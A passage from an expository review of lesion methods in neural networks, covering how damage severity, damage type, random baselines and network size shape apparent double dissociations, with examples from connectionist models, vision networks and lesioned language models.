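In one of Guest and colleagues' experiments, testing any single lesion size would be misleading. They took a network that selects the actions for making tea or coffee and multiplied its weights by a constant below one. Coffee making failed only when the constant was below 0.88, and tea making only when it was below 0.49. With a constant of 0.7, the damage appears to abolish coffee making and spare tea making. Damaging the same weights shows no dissociation at 0.95, where both tasks survive, or at 0.4, where both fail. Coffee making may fail sooner partly because its sequences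 have 37 steps, compared with 20 for tea.

Severity can change the kind of error as well as the number. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave a picture-naming test to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. Clinicians use the test with people who have aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. The researchers added noise to the weights of one layer at a time, varying the layer (40 options), the share of its units affected (ten levels) and the strength of the noise (ten levels). They ran all 4,000 combinations with 50 random seeds.

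Correct answers fell from 96.5% at the mildest setting to 0.6% at the harshest. As damage to the last ten layers increased, the model first replaced correct names with words of related meaning, then with invented words. Researchers who lesioned two sets of late-layer units at different strengths might therefore see wrong words after one lesion and invented words after the other, and mistake a difference in severity for a difference in function.

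### Are different kinds of damage interchangeable?

Removing units, cutting connections and adding noise affect a unit's input differently, although modellers have often assumed that the choice between them does not matter, and several early studies supported that assumption. Before damage, the unit receives the sum Σwx, where each x is an incoming activation and w is the weight on its connection. The table shows the average of that sum after each kind of damage, and its variance over random draws, when the incoming activations are otherwise unchanged.

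| Damage | Average input | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each connection with probability q | (1 − q)Σwx | q(1 − q)Σw²x² |
| Remove each sending unit with probability q | (1 − q)Σwx | q(1 − q)Σw²x² |
| Add noise with standard deviation σ to the weights | Σwx | σ²Σx² |
| Add noise with standard deviation σ to the activations | Σwx | σ²Σw² |
| Multiply every weight by k | kΣwx | 0 |

Cutting half the connections halves the average input to a receiving unit and also makes that input erratic. Noise only makes the input erratic, while scaling only shrinks it. Removing units affects any single receiving unit in the same way as cutting connections, but a removed unit disappears from every receiver's input at once.

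Guest and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in a network that had learned the names, appearance and verbal descriptions of 48 objects. They damaged it in four ways and compared how well it could still name animals and artefacts. They used two training sets, one supplied with the network's software and one they generated from a template in the paper that first described the network. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for the area between the accuracy curves for animals and artefacts. The area is positive when artefact naming survived better and negative when animal naming did.

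| Damage | Software's training set | Template's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to 0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Weight noise | 0.068 to 0.079 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| Removing units | 0.001 to 0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Scaling weights | 0.007 to 0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

With the template's training set, cutting connections mainly harmed artefact naming, while noise mainly harmed animal naming. This has the form of a double dissociation, even though both kinds of damage affected the same connections throughout an undivided network. The opposite effects of cutting and noise generally held when the researchers generated the training set 20 times. The effects of removing units and scaling weights varied too much to support a conclusion.

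The training sets differed in the number of features per animal, a detail that few people would have thought to report. Animals had about 42 features each in the software's set and 36 in the template's, while artefacts had nearly the same number in both. When Guest and colleagues gave the template's animals as many features as the software's, they reproduced the software set's results. Feature counts might matter because, in the formula for weight noise, every active input adds to the variance.

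The area between two curves can hide differences between tasks, because its positive and negative parts cancel when small lesions impair one task more and large lesions impair the other more. The area also depends on the range of damage, so the signs in the table are easier to compare across rows than the magnitudes.

In the tea and coffee network, by contrast, four of the five kinds of damage produced the same pattern of errors. Mild damage mostly made the network skip or insert whole subtasks, such as adding sugar, and severe damage disrupted the steps within them. The fifth kind, scaling, caused no errors above its threshold and only omissions below it. Whether kinds of damage are interchangeable therefore depends on the network and what it has learned, so researchers have to test more than one kind before assuming that they are.

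Yang and colleagues also compared noise with setting weights to zero, using an earlier group of 81 patients. For each patient, they looked for settings at which the model's counts of seven response types, such as correct names and invented words, resembled the patient's. Noise matched 80.7% of patients on at least six types, compared with 56.2% and 54.2% for two versions of zeroing. They attributed the advantage to noise being a graded form of damage.

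The comparison is hard to interpret because their noise is no milder than zeroing. They multiplied each weight w by 1 + ε, where ε has a standard deviation σ between 1.1 and 2. The expected squared change is σ²w², which is at least 1.21w², whereas zeroing the weight gives a squared change of w². Even the weakest noise reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights. Noise also has a strength setting that zeroing lacks, which gives the search more distinct lesions to choose from. The two versions of zeroing should be equivalent, but they matched all seven types for 26.5% and 6.7% of patients, so something other than the kind of damage must have affected the results.

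### Selected and random units across severities

In their main analysis, Yang and colleagues compared the model with 278 patients and counted a response type as matched if the difference was within a tolerance based on how much people's scores vary between two sittings. They matched 97.8% of patients on at least six of the seven types when they chose the best of 200,000 runs, across all settings and seeds, for each patient. Searching that many runs raises the figure, and it fell to 55.8% when they judged each setting by its median result over the seeds.

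They then tested whether it mattered which units received the noise. A localizer ranked the units in each layer by how strongly their responses to one picture differed from those to the others. On 20 of the seeds, noise in the top-ranked units matched 58.3% of patients on at least six types, and noise in an equal number of random units matched 59.4%. For 95% of patients, the best layer, proportion and noise strength were also the same.

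This result resembles mass action within a layer, where the amount of damage matters more than its exact location. But the comparison is weaker than its sample of patients suggests, because random sets overlap more with the localizer's choices as lesions grow. If the noise affects 70% of a layer's units, a random set will contain about 70% of the localizer's choices, and at 100% the two sets are identical. Results from the larger lesions could therefore hide a real difference at 10%. The researchers also did not test a second task, so the result does not show whether the localizer's units are specific to naming.

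The random control in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* shows how lesion severity can change the conclusion of a comparison. The researchers zeroed the key, MLP gate or MLP up matrices in the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B and, as a control, zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen weights. They scored the model's responses for 21 symptoms adapted from aphasia tests, such as repetition and missing words. The intact model's responses averaged 27.4 words.

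| Matrix and severity | Words, target lesion | Words, random lesion | With a symptom, target | With a symptom, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, 75% | 18.2 | 25.9 | 70% | 80% |
| Key, 100% | 2.9 | 26.9 | 80% | 83% |
| Gate, 75% | 22.1 | 29.1 | 100% | 88% |
| Gate, 100% | 1.0 | 26.5 | 90% | 97% |
| Up, 75% | 40.7 | 29.1 | 100% | 88% |
| Up, 100% | 1.0 | 26.5 | 90% | 97% |

At 75% severity, the gate and up lesions caused symptoms more often than the random lesions did. At 100%, they reduced the model's responses to a single word or string of punctuation and caused symptoms slightly less often than the random lesions did. Responses that short can show few symptoms, so the symptom rate no longer reflected the damage. Response length clearly separates target from random lesions at 100%, but at 75% the up lesion produced longer responses than the random one did. With only three random draws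 per condition in one model, none of these comparisons could reach statistical significance by the ranking method.

### Why deficits do not add up

Let D₁ and D₂ be the deficits from ablating two units separately, and D₁₂ the deficit from ablating both. If damage were additive, D₁₂ would equal D₁ + D₂. But if either unit can supply the answer without the other, D₁ and D₂ are both zero, while D₁₂ may be large. If the units form a chain, with one processing the other's output, ablating either breaks the chain and ablating both does no further harm, so D₁₂ = D₁ = D₂.

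Later layers can also compensate for an earlier lesion. When an ablation removes a component's output from the residual stream, a later attention head or MLP block receives a different input and may write more of the missing information than it normally would. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, so removing one component's output can increase the relative weight of the others. Unlike redundancy, which is already present in the intact network, compensation is a response to the lesion. To distinguish the two, researchers need to record what the later layers write with and without the ablation.

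*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports non-additive damage in Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven times as many parameters as the study's main models. Ablating matrices in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. Zeroing 25% of the gate weights in several layers at once caused repetition loops in 41% of responses, while zeroing 25% of the key weights in several layers caused them in only 2%. Adding up the effects of single-layer lesions would have predicted no loops in either case.

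Redundant or compensating layers could explain this, but so could a threshold. Each lesion may make the model slightly more prone to repeating itself, with no visible effect until the combined change is large enough. Measuring the probability of a repeated word after each single-layer lesion would help distinguish these explanations, because that probability should change slightly if there is a threshold and not at all if other layers compensate perfectly.

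A backup can also create a dissociation. If task A has a backup in a later layer and task B does not, ablating a unit that both tasks use will harm only B. Extending the lesion to more layers may remove the dissociation.

Compensation also has limits, because an early lesion evidently passes on more damage than the remaining layers can repair. Yang and colleagues found that average accuracy was 20.2% when they damaged the first layer and 71.9% when they damaged the last. In the smaller models of the aphasia study, lesions beyond about 70% of the way through the network had almost no effect. If compensation were the main influence on deficits, early lesions should have been the mildest, since they leave the most layers to repair the damage.

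### Matching by overall damage

A sweep lets researchers match lesions by their effect instead of their size. They choose a measure of general performance, such as loss on ordinary text, and record how much the target lesion worsens it. They then enlarge or strengthen the random lesion until it worsens that measure by the same amount, and compare the two lesions on the tasks of interest.

These numbers, which are invented, show how matching can change the conclusion. Text loss is in nats and the deficits are in percentage points.

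| Units ablated | Rise in text loss | Deficit on task A | Deficit on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% random | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| 5% random | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10% random | 0.25 | 25 | 4 |
| 20% random | 0.60 | 50 | 20 |
| 1% target | 0.25 | 25 | 20 |

Lesioning the target units does 23 points more damage on A and 20 more on B than lesioning a random 1% of units, so the target units seem to matter for both tasks, and slightly more for A. Compared with the random lesion that does equal general damage, the target lesion does no extra damage on A and 16 points more on B. No random lesion in the table produces deficits of 25 points on A and 20 on B, so more general damage is a poor explanation for the target lesion's effect.

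The choice of general measure can bias the result. If the target units serve grammar, ablating them will raise the loss on ordinary text, because ordinary text is grammatical. Matching on that loss then makes the random lesion more severe to compensate for the effect under study. A difference that remains after matching is therefore more informative than one that disappears.

The measure used to set lesion severity must also be able to vary with the amount of damage. Guest and colleagues discuss an earlier study that used the 48-object type of network to simulate two groups of patients, one with semantic dementia and one with brain damage from a herpes infection. The researchers adjusted the damage until the network had the same score as each patient on matching words to pictures, then compared the groups on naming. One patient in each group had a perfect matching score, so it is unclear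 how anyone could choose a level of damage for those two.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* used several kinds of matching to check whether damage to attention and damage to MLP blocks cause different symptoms. It measured the difference between two sets of symptom rates as the Euclidean distance between them. On average, attention and MLP lesions of the same percentage differed by 3.73 percentage points. Moving from one severity level to the next typically changed the symptoms by 3.68 points, so a mismatch of one level could produce a difference about as large.

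When each MLP lesion was paired with the attention lesion that caused the most similar number of symptoms, a difference of 4.60 points remained (95% confidence interval 3.37 to 6.33). This is good evidence that the two kinds of lesion differ in more than severity, at least as this scoring method measures it.

The researchers then paired lesions in two models that changed both the next-word predictions and the final layer's activations by similar amounts. Across the 96 pairs, the median gap between the two lesions was about 5% to 7% on each measure. Their symptoms still differed by a median of 27.2 points (16.7 in Gemma and 39.8 in Llama).

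Those figures look much more impressive than 4.60, but they compare individual lesions, each tested on only 20 prompts, so chance differences inflate them. In a separate check on Gemma, with ten symptoms and a different scoring model, key and MLP lesions differed by 17.3 points. Removing a different random 75% of the same matrix's weights changed the symptoms by 13.5 points, so much of Gemma's matched difference could be noise.

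*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* reports a large effect without such matching. The study used brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. The researchers used six language models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the scans. They ranked each weight by its size multiplied by how strongly further training pushed to change it, then zeroed the 1% that ranked highest across all three languages. This reduced the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by 60.32% on average.

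In Qwen2.5-7B, the same lesion raised perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Giving equal probability to each of Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would produce a perplexity of about 150,000, so the lesioned model predicted text far worse than uniform guessing. It would be surprising if its activations still predicted brain activity well. The random control removed the same number of weights, but the ranking tends to select large weights, so the target lesion probably removed more total weight magnitude as well as more relevant weights.

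The paper identifies this general loss of competence as an unresolved confound and calls for lesions of varying percentages in addition to the performance-matched control. Shrinking the core lesion before enlarging the random one would make sense, because there is little left to compare once both models have collapsed.

This confound is less of a problem for the study's language-specific lesions, which zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most for each language relative to the other two. In Mistral-8B, each of these lesions weakened brain prediction most for native speakers of the matching language. Differences in overall severity cannot explain why the most affected group changed with the lesion. However, the English and French lesions also weakened prediction more for each other's speakers than for Chinese speakers.

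## Double dissociations from random damage in small networks

Two random lesions of the same size remove different connections, so one damaged copy of a network may be more impaired on task A and another on task B. Anyone who damages enough copies will find a pair that looks like a double dissociation. This can happen even when the tasks are equally fragile.

### Picking the extreme copies

Suppose random lesions lower the scores on both tasks by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each task and a correlation of 0.5 between the two deficits. Call the deficit on A minus the deficit on B the gap. It averages zero, and its variance is

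10² + 10² − (2 × 0.5 × 10 × 10) = 100

so its standard deviation is also 10 points. The table assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve.

| Damaged copies | Expected largest gap in each direction | Chance of finding gaps of 20 points or more in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 4% |
| 100 | 25 points | 81% |
| 1,000 | 32 points | over 99% |

With 100 randomly lesioned copies, the most lopsided copy in each direction might lose 33 points on one task and 8 on the other. That pair is a crossover between lesions, so a single shared resource can't explain it. Each lesion really did harm one task more, because it happened to remove connections that task relied on. But those connections may be scattered across the network and need not form a part with its own function.

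If a researcher chooses two sets of units in advance and predicts which task each will harm, two random sets would both produce gaps of at least 20 points in the predicted directions only about once in 1,900 attempts. Those odds don't apply when cases are chosen after the fact, as when neuropsychologists write up their most striking patients or a network researcher ablates every unit in turn and reports the most selective ones.

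Researchers can test a dissociation against chance by reusing the random sets from an ordinary baseline and ranking them by gap (deficit on A minus deficit on B) instead of by deficit. The target set for A should have a larger gap than nearly all of the random sets, and the target set for B should have a more negative gap than nearly all of them. Retesting on new examples can't replace this comparison, because a lesion that happened to hit connections much more important to one task will still affect that task more on the new examples.

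Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, plotted such a distribution. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to turn the sound of an English noun into its plural, or the sound of a verb into its past tense. They made 1,065 damaged copies, each missing a different random 3% of the connections, and expressed every score as a percentage of the intact network's. Scores on regular verbs formed a skewed bell curve, ranging from little to severe impairment. Scores on irregular nouns formed a similar curve, and the two sets of scores were only partly correlated. Some copies had therefore kept irregular nouns and lost regular verbs, while others showed the reverse.

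The small number of irregular nouns probably widened the spread. The intact network got only 20 of the 26 right, so each word lost or gained moved the score by 5 points. If each of those 20 words had an independent 70% chance of surviving, the score would have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The same calculation gives less than 2 points for the roughly 800 regular verbs. Their curve is much wider than that, which means many verbs must have survived or failed together.

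Some pairs of word types dissociated better than others. Very few copies retained irregular verbs much better than regular ones. This pattern is one half of the contrast between regular and irregular inflection that prompted the study.

Juola and Plunkett suspect that the same thing could happen to arbitrary groups of words. One could check this by randomly sorting the words into groups of the original sizes and measuring the gaps that the same 1,065 lesions produce between them. If the gaps between irregular nouns and regular verbs were no larger than those between the random groups, the dissociation would not be evidence about inflection. The paper does not include this comparison.

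Of the four controls, the size-matched random baseline is unusually complete in this study because all the lesions are random, and that baseline itself contains double dissociations. Dividing by the intact scores adjusted for starting accuracy but not for fragility. Juola and Plunkett did not vary the replacement value or, in this analysis, the severity.

### Rules and exceptions in a network with 16 hidden units

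Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to copy a string of eight binary digits. If the first four digits were all 1s or all 0s, the network had to flip the last three, an exception they call a sub-rule. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 follow the rule and 32 follow the sub-rule, and the networks saw each sub-rule string twice as often as each rule string. The table gives the strongest dissociations in a typical network.

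| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on sub-rule strings |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Scaling weights randomly | 37.1% | 100.0% |
| Adding noise to weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

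Damage to all the weights always harmed the sub-rule more. Removing a single unit or connection could harm either the rule or the sub-rule more, and removing each of the two hidden units in turn produced a crossover between lesions. Bullinaria and Chater got similar results with a different algorithm, which adds hidden units during training.

They judged each dissociation with a chi-square test, which compares the errors on the two kinds of string with the numbers expected by chance. However, they also applied the test to networks with completely random weights, which should have got about half the digits wrong on either kind of string. In 10,000 trials, 806 differences reached p < 0.01, when about 100 should have, and 85 reached p < 0.0001, when about one should have.

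The likely reason is that the test treats errors on different strings as independent. All the sub-rule strings begin with 1111 or 0000, so a network that gets one of them wrong tends to make the same mistake on others. On a different task, which depended on whether a count of digits was odd or even, Bullinaria and Chater found far fewer dissociations than the test predicted. The test's p-values can therefore be too low or too high. A baseline of random lesions avoids this problem because the errors it produces are correlated in the same way.

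A little relearning after the damage could create, abolish or reverse a dissociation in networks with few spare units. When networks had plenty of spare units, relearning repaired all the deficits.

### How much each unit contributes

The network in the table had twice as many hidden units as the task requires, yet losing one of them could still cause errors on half of the rule strings. Bullinaria explains this by dividing each unit's contribution to an output's weighted sum by the total. Suppose the contributions are +12, −9 and +2, which add up to 5. The largest is 2.4 times the total, and removing it changes the sum to −7, which reverses the answer. A unit like that is almost a module by itself, even if it has no identifiable function.

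He compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned the same mixture of regular and irregular items. Many contributions were larger than the total with 30 hidden units, but very few were with 100.

The effect of size is easy to calculate when all contributions are equal. If a lesion removes each of n contributions with probability q, the sum that remains varies between lesions by this fraction of its average:

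√(q / ((1 − q)n))

With q = 0.1, the variation is about 11% for 10 contributions, 3% for 100 and 1% for 1,000. Large contributions of opposite sign make the variation much larger. As the variation shrinks, equal-sized lesions do increasingly similar damage, leaving only the average difference in fragility between the tasks.

Bullinaria reports that when he and Chater scaled up their networks in a 1995 study, the lesions that mainly harmed regular items disappeared, leaving a single dissociation in which irregular items were more fragile. He concludes that avoiding such artefacts may take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

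This work did not match task difficulty, and the results of damaging all weights suggest that the sub-rule was much more fragile. The networks with random weights provided a check on the chi-square test but not a size-matched baseline for the lesions. Bullinaria and Chater tried several kinds of damage but did not compare replacement values. The 1995 study added tests at different levels of damage, in which regular items withstood more damage than irregular ones.

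Real modules are also harder to find with random lesions in larger networks. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which 100 serve only long multiplication, another 100 serve only long division, and both tasks share the rest. A random lesion of 4 units has about a 25% chance of hitting the multiplication module and missing the division module entirely. For a lesion of 40 units, the chance is about 1 in 200,000. Finding no double dissociations after large random lesions is therefore weak evidence that a network has no separate modules.

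### Concrete and abstract words

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". One patient could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, while another read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) modelled the disorder with a network that learned to read 40 words by mapping spelling to meaning and meaning to sound. Each meaning was a pattern over 98 features, and concrete words had more active features than abstract ones. A loop of "clean-up" units corrected a roughly right pattern until it matched the meaning of a known word.

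In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) found that cutting the connections from spelling towards meaning mostly impaired abstract words, while cutting the connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired concrete words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words have more features, which let them make better use of the clean-up loop, so they depend less on the forward connections.

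This contrast between pathways reflects a real but partial division of labour, since both kinds of word use both pathways. Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two places modules.

Individual lesions produced another double dissociation. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could impair either kind of word more than the other. Comparing one lesion in each pathway might therefore have shown the reverse of the average pattern. The hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so single connections probably mattered a great deal.

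Plaut's network was trained until it read every word correctly, so accuracy before damage was equal for all words. Comparing random lesions within one pathway provided a random baseline and showed that the location of the damage did not determine which words the network misread. Every lesion removed connections, so the comparison did not test other replacement values. The replication gives the clearest evidence on the effect of lesion severity.

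Malharin and colleagues used a simpler network, in which 51 letter units connect directly to 113 meaning units and the meaning units connect to one another. They trained ten versions of the network on 80 words, using different starting weights, and made ten copies of each trained version. In each copy, they removed between 10% and 80% of the connections, either from letter units to meaning units or among the meaning units.

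At every level of damage to the letter connections, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones. Copies of the same trained network did not cluster together, so the differences came mainly from which connections were missing. The effects of damage among the meaning units varied much less. Apart from a few borderline cases at low severity, this damage always impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

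The architecture may explain why chance affected the outcome more when lesions hit the letter connections than when they hit the connections among meaning units. Each word has only three or four letters, so each meaning unit receives three or four active letter inputs. If a lesion removes 10% of the letter connections, about a third of the meaning units with four active inputs lose at least one. The connections among meaning units are far more numerous, and each one probably contributes less.

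The deficits for concrete words are harder to interpret because Malharin and colleagues measured them as the Euclidean distance between the network's output and the correct features. If damage reduced every output to zero, a word with 16 active features would be at a distance of 4 and one with 4 would be at a distance of 2. Concrete words would then look more impaired because they have more features. This bias cannot explain why most lesions of the letter connections had the opposite effect, but it may have produced some of the exceptions.

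Malharin and colleagues matched the two kinds of word on performance before damage, but not on number of features. They plotted all 100 random lesions at each of eight severities, and the double dissociation within the letter pathway appeared at all eight. They counted any copy that did worse on concrete words, however small the difference, so the plots are better evidence of variation than of strong dissociations. Like Plaut, they damaged the network only by removing connections.

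### Whether dissociations follow learned specialization

A lesion might also have a selective effect because it hit a unit that had become specialized during training. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, tested this by comparing what each hidden unit responded to with the errors its removal caused. They trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's digit task and set each network's 16 hidden units to zero one at a time. On average, removing a unit harmed performance more on rule strings for 3.9 of the 16 units and more on sub-rule strings for 4.75. Removing any of the other units harmed performance on both about equally or on neither.

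In the network described in detail, ten units each encoded a single input digit. Removing any one of nine of these units caused more errors on rule strings than on sub-rule strings, while removing the tenth harmed neither kind of string more than the other. Three more units encoded the sub-rule strings, and removing them caused more errors on those strings. The remaining three units had no interpretable role, and removing them had little effect.

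Medler and colleagues also measured how much each unit's activation varied between inputs, which they treat as a sign of specialization. In this network, this variability accounted for 78% of the variation in the number of errors. But zero ablation tends to be a larger lesion for units with more variable activations, so the correlation may partly reflect lesion size. The match between what a unit encoded and which strings failed is better evidence of specialization, because lesion size alone would not predict it.

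They repeated the experiment with logic problems, using networks with nine hidden units. In one network, removing unit 5 caused 192 errors on "if … then" arguments and none on other types, while removing unit 6 caused 192 errors on "not both" arguments and none on other types. This is a very clean double dissociation, yet unit 5 also responded to "not both" arguments. The errors revealed only half of what unit 5 encoded, presumably because the network could classify "not both" arguments without it. In a second network, whose units used a standard S-shaped response curve, activation variance did not reliably predict the number of errors.

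Medler and colleagues did not match the tasks for difficulty. They removed every hidden unit in turn, so each deficit can be compared with those from all other single-unit lesions. Lopsided deficits are common in this comparison. They never removed more than one unit at a time, and the only replacement value they used was zero.

### Do these results depend on small networks or extreme cases?

Shallice dismissed the earliest demonstrations because they used tiny networks in which single units mattered too much. In 1988 he saw no evidence that two lesions of a properly distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater's results with larger networks support his view. Juola and Plunkett's result is harder to dismiss because of network size, since a fully connected network with layers the size of theirs has about 58,000 connections, and each lesion would have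 removed about 1,700. However, they deliberately lesioned their network when it had only just encountered its whole vocabulary and was performing at its worst, and they did not measure how evenly performance depended on the connections.

Even a large network can produce chance dissociations if the researcher removes only a few influential parts. Language models are much larger than any network in this section, but in Xu's study, removing five random attention heads from the same layers of Pythia 1B caused deficits with a standard deviation of 29.5 points, so some heads evidently contribute far more than others.

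The dissociations are extreme cases in some studies but not in others. In Juola and Plunkett's network, they came from the tails of the distribution. In Medler and colleagues' networks, more than half of all single-unit lesions harmed one kind of string clearly more than the other. Chater came to think that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs its own supporting evidence.

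Ablating every unit in turn does not always reveal a double dissociation. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, every single-unit ablation impaired performance on invented words more than on real ones. One would expect this if no unit contributed very much and invented words were easier to disrupt. The researchers trained their recurrent networks on the 30,000 most frequent English words and tested them on 800 real words and 400 invented ones, excluding invented words that closely resembled real ones.

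The single dissociation is not good evidence against two separate routes either. If each route used many units, it could still work after losing any one unit, and finding it would require removing the right group of units together.

The test set matched real and invented words for length and for whether they were built from smaller meaningful parts, but it could not match them for familiarity, so difficulty remains a good explanation. Removing each unit in turn gave a complete size-matched comparison for single-unit lesions, and no removal reversed the pattern. Because these lesions were all the same size and kind, they could not show whether severity or the replacement value would change the result.

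## Face, object and multi-task networks

The lesions in those small networks were random or removed one unit at a time. In larger networks, researchers usually ablate a whole set of units, chosen because they matter for a task or respond strongly to one kind of input.

### Faces and objects in one network

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, asked why the human brain handles faces in dedicated regions. They suspected that separation is a good solution for any system that has to recognise both faces and other things. Networks trained only on faces or only on objects did poorly on the other category. A single network trained on both tasks developed separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in its design required this.

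Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, lesioned this network again and published its accuracies. The network is a VGG16, a standard image model, trained to identify 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. For each task, the target units were the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal harmed performance on that task the most.

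| Task | Intact accuracy | Own filters ablated | Loss in points | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 92.54% | 30.45% | 62.1 | 67% |
| Objects | 52.34% | 21.19% | 31.2 | 60% |

Miao and Dobs report a face loss of 59.8 points, but the two accuracies they give differ by 62.1. Face recognition lost twice as many points as object recognition but only a slightly larger share of its original accuracy, so the table is not good evidence that face recognition depends more heavily on its filters than object recognition does.

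Miao and Dobs report each lesion's effect only on its own task. They rely on the 2022 study for the claim that the filters are specific, which depends on how well the network performs each task after the other task's filters are lesioned.

Dobs and colleagues also found segregation for other visual categories, to varying degrees. This variation is some evidence that the segregation comes from the networks and not from the method, because if ranking and ablating filters made any two tasks look separate, the choice of categories should have mattered little. However, pairs of categories also differ in difficulty and in how much they look alike.

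### Retraining after the lesion

Miao and Dobs asked whether a network that loses its specialised filters develops new ones. They retrained the network on one task or on both, and either ablated the filters once at the start, so that the filters could recover, or kept them disabled throughout.

Face recognition returned to its original level or better whenever the retraining included faces, even if the face filters, or both the face and the object filters, stayed disabled. Miao and Dobs conclude that the filters are not strictly necessary. That is true of the architecture, which can evidently learn the tasks without them, but the trained network did need them, since it lost two-thirds of its accuracy when they were disabled. Meyes and colleagues' work on an image classifier also gives reason to expect recovery after retraining, and such recovery does not count against a dissociation measured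 before retraining.

When the ablation was temporary, the object filters largely resumed their old role. Removing them again after retraining reduced performance about as much as it had in the original network. The face filters resumed their role more fully after retraining on both tasks than after retraining on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between tasks pushes the network back towards its old division of labour.

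With the face filters permanently disabled, other parts of the network had to take over face recognition. Removing the object filters still harmed object recognition about as much as before, so Miao and Dobs infer that the network had not recruited them for faces. But the same filters could support both object and face recognition. Ablating the object filters and measuring *face* recognition would have tested this directly. Miao and Dobs acknowledge that they did not look for newly face-selective units, so it remains unknown whether such units formed or face processing spread across many filters.

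The retraining study used none of the four controls for its lesions. Accuracy on the tasks differed by 40 points before lesioning, and the study had no random-filter baseline. Miao and Dobs do not specify the replacement value, and every target set contained 20% of the layer.

### Selective units in a network trained without categories

The face and object network had learned two labelled tasks, so its division might reflect the labels. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained a network without labels. They used 1.2 million photographs to train AlexNet, an older image network, to represent altered copies of the same photograph similarly and different photographs differently.

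They then used a localizer from brain imaging to find the units in every layer that responded significantly more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to the other kinds of picture. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of the four, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The untrained network's selectivity was also weaker and did not carry over to a new set of pictures.

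To measure recognition, Prince and colleagues trained a simple readout to name 1,000 object categories from the network's final features. They counted a category as recognised if it was among the readout's top five guesses, which happened 61.5% of the time on average. They then set every face unit in every layer to zero, and did the same for the other three sets.

None of the 1,000 categories is "face". Ablating the face units mainly harmed recognition of dog breeds and of objects usually photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Ablating the word units harmed recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. The result therefore concerns whatever activates these units, which is broader than their names suggest.

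The ten categories most affected by the face lesion lost 53.2 points on average, while the scene lesion improved the same ten by 2.4 points. The other sets showed similar contrasts. Each lesion did the most harm to different categories, so unequal difficulty cannot explain the pattern. Across all 1,000 categories, the damage from one lesion was almost uncorrelated with the damage from another (mean r = 0.02).

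Picking the ten most damaged categories out of 1,000 after seeing the damage would make almost any lesion look selective, so Prince and colleagues chose the categories on one set of images and measured the damage on another. As a baseline, they zeroed equal numbers of random units in each layer, and the damage no longer varied meaningfully between categories.

Replacing activations with zero raises a harder problem. Accuracy fell more for categories that had activated the target units more strongly, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and change in accuracy. But zeroing units that are active on dogs and nearly inactive on bridges is also a much larger lesion for dogs than for bridges. Random units do not create this imbalance because their preferences average out, so the random baseline cannot correct for it.

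Prince and colleagues would say that the imbalance is intended, because units in this network pass on only positive activations, so a unit that is silent for bridges contributes nothing to recognising them. This argument seems right for silent units but is less convincing for units that are moderately active on everything. For those units, mean ablation would separate the loss of a constant signal from the loss of information about faces.

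Prince and colleagues included one of the four controls, a random baseline matched for unit count in each layer, and the selective pattern disappeared. They did not match categories for difficulty, but comparing different lesions on the same categories serves the same purpose. They used only zero as the replacement value. To test severity, they tried smaller face lesions. The correlation was −0.61 for the full set of face units, −0.54 when they ablated only the most selective 1% of face units in each layer, and −0.60 when they ablated those in a single layer. The pattern therefore holds for smaller lesions, although the correlation does not measure the size of the deficits.

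### Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

Unlike most image networks, recurrent networks can hold information in memory between stimuli. In a 2019 study, neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 units each on 20 tasks at once. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and in another, in the opposite direction. In others, it had to choose the stronger of two stimuli, sometimes after a delay.

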